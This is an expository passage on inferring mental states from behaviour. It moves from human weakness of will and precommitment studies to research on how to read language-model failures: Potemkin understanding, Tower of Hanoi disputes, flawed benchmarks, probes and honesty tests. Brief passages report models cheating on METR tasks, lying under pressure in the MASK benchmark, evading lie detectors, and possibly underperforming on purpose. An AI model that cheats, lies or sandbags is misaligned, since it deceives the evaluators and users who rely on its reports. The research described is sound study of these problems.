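Michael Bratman objected in 1979 that someone can conclude outright that she ought to stop drinking and still pour another glass. This seems right, and Davidson can answer it only by denying that she reached that conclusion. If, as Davidson holds, actions always match a person's outright judgement, the action alone can never show that her will was weak, so an observer needs separate evidence of what she thought best, everything considered.

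### A weak will, a changed mind or a false belief?

Suppose a woman resolves to give up smoking and a week later lights a cigarette. She may still think she shouldn't, she may have decided that smoking is worth it after all, or she may wrongly believe that one cigarette can't start her smoking again.

| | Weak will | Changed mind | False belief about consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked as she lights it | Says she shouldn't | Says it is worth it | Says one won't hurt |
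| Afterwards | Regrets it, though nothing surprised her | Has no regrets | Regrets it once she learns the result |
| Offered a way to bind herself | May accept | Refuses | Sees no need for it |
| Over several weeks | Goes back and forth with the temptation | Keeps to her new view | Stops once she knows better |

Aristotle used regret in this way. He thought a weak-willed person is prone to it, while a self-indulgent one, who acts on her considered choice, isn't. The timing is informative because regret that comes before any bad news can't be a response to it. But people also express regret because others expect it, and someone may change her mind twice in an evening.

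Asking the smoker at the time doesn't settle the question either. Richard Holton argued in 1999 that temptation often changes people's judgement for a while, so the smoker sincerely thinks one cigarette worthwhile as she lights it. She isn't then acting against her judgement, but Holton still calls her weak-willed because she made her resolution to resist such moments and gave it up too easily.

*Precommitment*, giving up an option in advance, is harder to explain by preference or false belief alone. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account where they could deposit their own money for six months. They got the money back if a urine test then showed that they weren't smoking. Otherwise it went to charity. A person who is content to smoke has no reason to accept, and one who has only underestimated the harm needs information rather than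 a financial penalty. Of the smokers offered the account, 11% accepted. Smokers who were offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't.

We learn very little when someone refuses such an offer. Suppose 11% of smokers who wish they could stop would accept, and 1% of contented smokers would. The first group is then 11 times as likely to accept, but 0.89 / 0.99, or about 0.9, times as likely to refuse, so a refusal hardly changes the odds that a smoker wishes they could stop. Many weak-willed people refuse because they don't expect to give in to temptation, like the naive agents in models of hyperbolic discounting, or because they expect to fail anyway and lose the money.

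People who reverse an earlier choice can also seem irrational when they only had a false belief. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week, then let them choose again when it arrived. Far more of them chose something unhealthy when they were about to eat it. This suggests weakness of will, since people who had just changed their minds should have switched in both directions. But the workers might have misjudged how hungry they would be, which is a false belief about their own future desires. Repeating the offer would help separate the two explanations. People who had misjudged their hunger should learn from a few weeks' experience and start ordering chocolate in advance, while weak-willed people who knew their own habits might keep ordering fruit and ask the experimenter not to let them switch.

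## What can a language model's failure show about what it knows?

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such model, GPT-4o, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about that word, GPT-4o correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

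Researchers can learn little about what a model knows from a single failure. They learn more by changing the test, asking for the same knowledge in another way, or measuring what happens inside the model. Some failures turn out to come from gaps in knowledge, and others from slips by the model or faults in the test.

### Fair comparisons

Firestone argues that a machine's strange errors may come from limits on how it can respond. He gives the example of image-recognition networks, which confidently label some patterns of visual noise as familiar objects. They label a jumble of black, white and grey bars "crossword puzzle", for instance. A person would describe the bars, but the network can't, because it has to pick from a fixed list of labels.

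Zhou and Firestone also made people choose from a limited set of labels. They showed people the noise images and asked them to pick between the network's label and one or more others from its list, such as "bagel" or "starfish". People picked the network's label more often than chance would predict. So the network's answer "crossword puzzle" may mean only that no other label on the list fits better. One small shared cue would be enough to beat chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people and networks see the images alike.

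Firestone accepts that some differences between people and networks remain even when the test is fair. Nine networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same or different did little better than guessing, though people find the task trivial. Poor vision couldn't explain the result, and neither could the labels, since people and networks chose between the same two. This failure is therefore much better evidence of a missing ability than failure on an unfair test.

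The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a related proposal in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 talk. She wants researchers to test language models with methods from the study of infants and animals, where nobody can assume that the subject solves a problem as a human adult would. One of her examples is the psychologist Oscar Pfungst, who in 1907 explained how a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. These failures showed that he couldn't do arithmetic and was watching the face to know when to stop tapping.

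Mitchell's group gave three models and a group of people puzzles that required them to work out a rule from examples, apply it to a new grid and state it. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people, so counting correct grids would overrate the models. The models did badly when the puzzles came as images instead of text, but counting correct grids would underrate them there, because they sometimes stated the right rule and then got something like the size of the grid wrong.

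A model might state one rule and use another. Mitchell trusts the stated rules because they nearly always matched the grids the models produced, including the wrong ones. That is decent evidence, though a model could also produce a grid first and then find a rule to fit it.

### Failing after a small change

A failure looks more damaging when a system solves a problem but then fails after an irrelevant detail changes, because it may never have had the concept. Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested GPT models on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They then shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse.

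This suggests the models had relied partly on familiarity with the ordinary alphabet. It isn't conclusive, because a new alphabet also adds work that may be hard for a model even if it is easy for people. A control question, such as which letter follows *p* in the new alphabet, can show whether the extra work is the obstacle.

A fierce dispute about such failures began with a paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). *The Illusion of Thinking* studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

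The models could solve the puzzle with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain number. They also wrote *less* working as the puzzles approached that point. When the researchers supplied the method, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises.

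Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test was to blame for the failures. In a second puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river by boat under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers had still scored the models as failing it. In the Tower of Hanoi, some models had stopped early and written that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. Several models did very well when Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, although he admits that he ran too few trials for a firm result.

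In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and pointed out that models had mostly failed with only three pairs. They also showed that length limits couldn't explain the Tower of Hanoi results. With eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, long before they would have run out of space.

That answers the point about length well. Lawsen's program test is harder to interpret than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise and the program probably appears many times in the training data. A model could reproduce the program without being able to follow it.

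Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It began to struggle with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. It easily solved river puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and small ones with a boat for two, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The river results are therefore weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

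### Many small slips

A model's accuracy may collapse suddenly as a puzzle gets longer, even if its error rate per move stays the same. Suppose a model knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but gets 1% of its moves wrong at random. It will finish the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, without an error 73% of the time (0.99^31), the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never.

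Real errors don't seem to be independent in this way. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose instead that tiny inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong symbol. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in which errors can plausibly go. When q is 2, the probability of getting a task of length c entirely right is

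1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The model works the same way at every length, but a graph of these scores would look like a collapse. The formula fitted most of the results from eight repetitive tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts, though it failed completely in one case. A good fit makes slips a serious alternative to missing understanding as an explanation for failure, but it doesn't rule out that a model changes its method on long tasks.

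Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried to remove the slips. They split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into its 1,048,575 moves and gave each move to a fresh copy of a model that saw only what it needed for that move. The copies answered repeatedly until one answer led every other by k votes. If a copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right move wins with probability

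1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

When p is 99%, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives 99%. The real system made no errors in over a million moves, using fairly small models that don't write out long reasoning.

So a model can make nearly every move correctly and still have almost no chance of completing the puzzle alone. The researchers had already divided the task into steps and used voting to correct errors, so their result shows that models can carry out the steps, but not whether a model could have found the plan.

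### Knowing the definition

Mancoridis and colleagues addressed the worry about missing concepts more directly. They use the term *keystone* for a smallest set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they understand a concept. A correct definition of a haiku might be a keystone, because people who misunderstand haikus tend to define them wrongly. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, they may pass the same test without understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *Potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

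In a test of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to use the concepts they had defined.

| Task, after a correct definition | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Change or complete an example | 0.40 | 40% |

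The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would score 1. A forum post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, argues that this inflates the results, but the post halves all three rates when only the first had been doubled. Its better objection is that the study tested no people. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so we don't know how unusual the models' pattern is. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood would make, but these are weaker evidence than a measured comparison.

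In another test, each model gave an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether its own answer was an example. The two responses contradicted each other about 32% of the time for GPT-4o and less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. GPT-4o's frequent contradictions suggest that many of its errors didn't come from a settled false belief.

Later studies also find that models fail to use knowledge they can state. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models accepted definitions the researchers had altered to be false, sometimes after noting in their reasoning that the definition was flawed. Some of the changes were subtle enough to fool people too.

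*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared questions about what characters know with questions that require using that knowledge. A model might recognise that a shopper can't know the crisps in a sealed tube are mouldy, yet predict that she will complain before buying them. On one set of stories, models scored 21 to 72 percentage points lower on the second kind of question. On another, the difference was at most 8.5 points. Step-by-step prompting and other interventions recovered part of the loss, so missing competence can't explain all of it.

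### When the test is wrong

A correct answer may also be recorded as a failure. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to repair faults in real software, and automatic checks grade the repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so some of their successes are doubtful too.

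Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that presents a task to a model and carries out its replies. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

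A lack of underlying ability can't explain the failures that disappeared when only the harness changed. If the harness's features just help the model keep track of what it has seen, they are like the pencil and paper that let Chomsky's reader untangle a difficult sentence. The standard score is still better for comparing models, because every model is tested with the same help.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a failure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person needs. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimates change with how METR scores cheating, and METR doesn't consider them robust. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 62.5%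 if the researchers leave those tasks out. Researchers can't tell from any of these figures whether the model could have done the 20 tasks honestly.

The required answer format can change which of two models ranks higher. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), models looked for the smallest set of features that was enough to determine a decision. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 50% of episodes and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 58%. But in 55 of its 120 episodes, Sonnet twice replied in prose instead of the computer format the test software required, so it automatically scored zero. Its 60 or so successes must have come from the other 65 episodes, a success rate of about 92%. That rate may overstate Sonnet's ability if the lost episodes were harder.

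A third model, Opus 5, refused all but 21 episodes. It got those 21 right, but they were easier than average. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes a similar problem in psychology experiments on models, where refusals determine which answers researchers see. It also warns against treating repeated answers from one model like answers from many people, because the model's answers vary far less.

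### Ignorance, or error despite knowledge?

When the test is sound and the answer is wrong, the model may have lacked the fact or failed to use it. To separate the two, Simhi and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, first asked models the same factual question several times and counted the fact as known if a model was consistently right. They then asked again in a setting that encouraged errors, for instance after a series of wrong answers to other questions. If the model now got a known fact wrong, they classified the answer as an error despite knowledge.

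Simhi and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the two kinds of error apart, and it partly succeeded. This is useful because a model that lacks a fact needs to look it up, whereas one that has it may only need better prompting. In a 2025 follow-up, Simhi and others found that models sometimes gave wrong answers with high certainty even when they had the fact. A teacher who classified confident errors as misconceptions would therefore misdiagnose these.

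The method misses facts that a model has but never states. To look for these, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, scored right and wrong answers to each question in two ways, once with the model's own output probabilities and once with a probe. They measured knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher than the wrong one. By this measure, three models had on average 40% more knowledge internally than they expressed. For some questions, the probe ranked the right answers above all the wrong ones, but the model didn't produce a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

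People also recognise names they can't recall, so this is less paradoxical than it sounds. But it means that a thousand wrong answers don't prove that a model holds no trace of the right one.

A model can also reach a right answer and then end with a wrong one. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) found that reasoning models often settled on an answer about a quarter of the way through their reasoning. On 164 programming problems, a method that stopped the reasoning early raised accuracy from 64.6% to 78.2%, because further reasoning had spoiled plans that were initially right.

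### False statement or false belief?

A model may also give a false answer even though its other answers suggest that it has the correct information. Ren and colleagues (2025) built the MASK benchmark to separate such answers from mistakes. They put a model under pressure to say something false, for example by having it answer on behalf of the organisers of the Fyre Festival, a notorious failed event, when someone asks whether customers were cheated. The researchers then ask about the same matter in neutral settings and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief.

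The benchmark measures accuracy by comparing a model's belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing its statement with that belief. If a model says nobody was cheated, both under pressure and in neutral settings, it is honest but wrong. If it says in neutral settings that people were cheated, its statement under pressure counts as a lie. Across about 1,500 such cases, larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and no model was openly honest more than 46% of the time. The remaining cases included evasive answers as well as lies.

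The design clearly improves on tests that count every false statement as dishonest, but it assumes that the neutral answer is sincere. Someone could object that a model writing for the festival is playing a part, as an actor does, and that the neutral answer may be another part. This objection matters less for users, because the festival's messages can mislead them either way.

Researchers have since tried to detect lies by looking inside a model. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tested three detection methods on lies and honest answers from four models. All three systematically missed some kinds of lies, especially when a reader couldn't tell from the conversation alone whether the model had lied.

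### What would count as believing or trying?

Researchers often describe models as having beliefs, and *TuringSpace* (2026) does so based on what models wrote while solving visual puzzles. The models switched from a wrong belief to the correct one in only 6.5% of attempts, almost always after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. Invented observations appeared in 85% of the longest quarter of written workings and 58% of the shortest quarter. These results resemble the way people hold on to a discredited opinion. But written working is also behaviour, and it may not reflect what produced the answer.

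Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed stricter conditions in 2024. To count as a belief, an internal state should be reasonably accurate, fit with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. By these standards, a model that rejects a third of its own examples of a concept probably has no definite belief about that concept, true or false.

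It is just as hard to tell whether a model is trying. Shojaee and colleagues took models' shorter working on hard puzzles as a sign of a limit on reasoning, while Lawsen thought the models were choosing to stop. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point out that when a puzzle is solved in stages, an early mistake ends the attempt and so shortens the total working. We therefore can't tell from the length of the working alone whether a model gave up.

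Changing the instructions is more informative, as long as the new ones don't also help with the task. In *Procedure without Judgment*, adding one sentence to the instructions raised Haiku's success rate from 58% to 75%. But that sentence told the model to remove any feature it could do without, which is part of the method, so the improvement doesn't show that Haiku had been holding back. Models can also underperform on purpose, and then even a fair test underestimates what they can do.

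Measurements of a model's internal states provide evidence that its answers alone cannot, but they also need interpreting. A probe can find information that the model never uses, or learn to recognise something that only tends to accompany truth. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that some probes trained to recognise true statements failed on simple negations, so those probes had presumably learned something other than truth.

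Changing a model's internal state is a stronger test. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark altered a model's activity along a direction that seemed to represent truth, and the model then treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This is good evidence that the model uses the information. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns agents observed only from outside, so these experiments go beyond the evidence it covers. But someone still has to decide which internal states to call beliefs and which to call goals, as with the unlabelled quantities in Alice's head.
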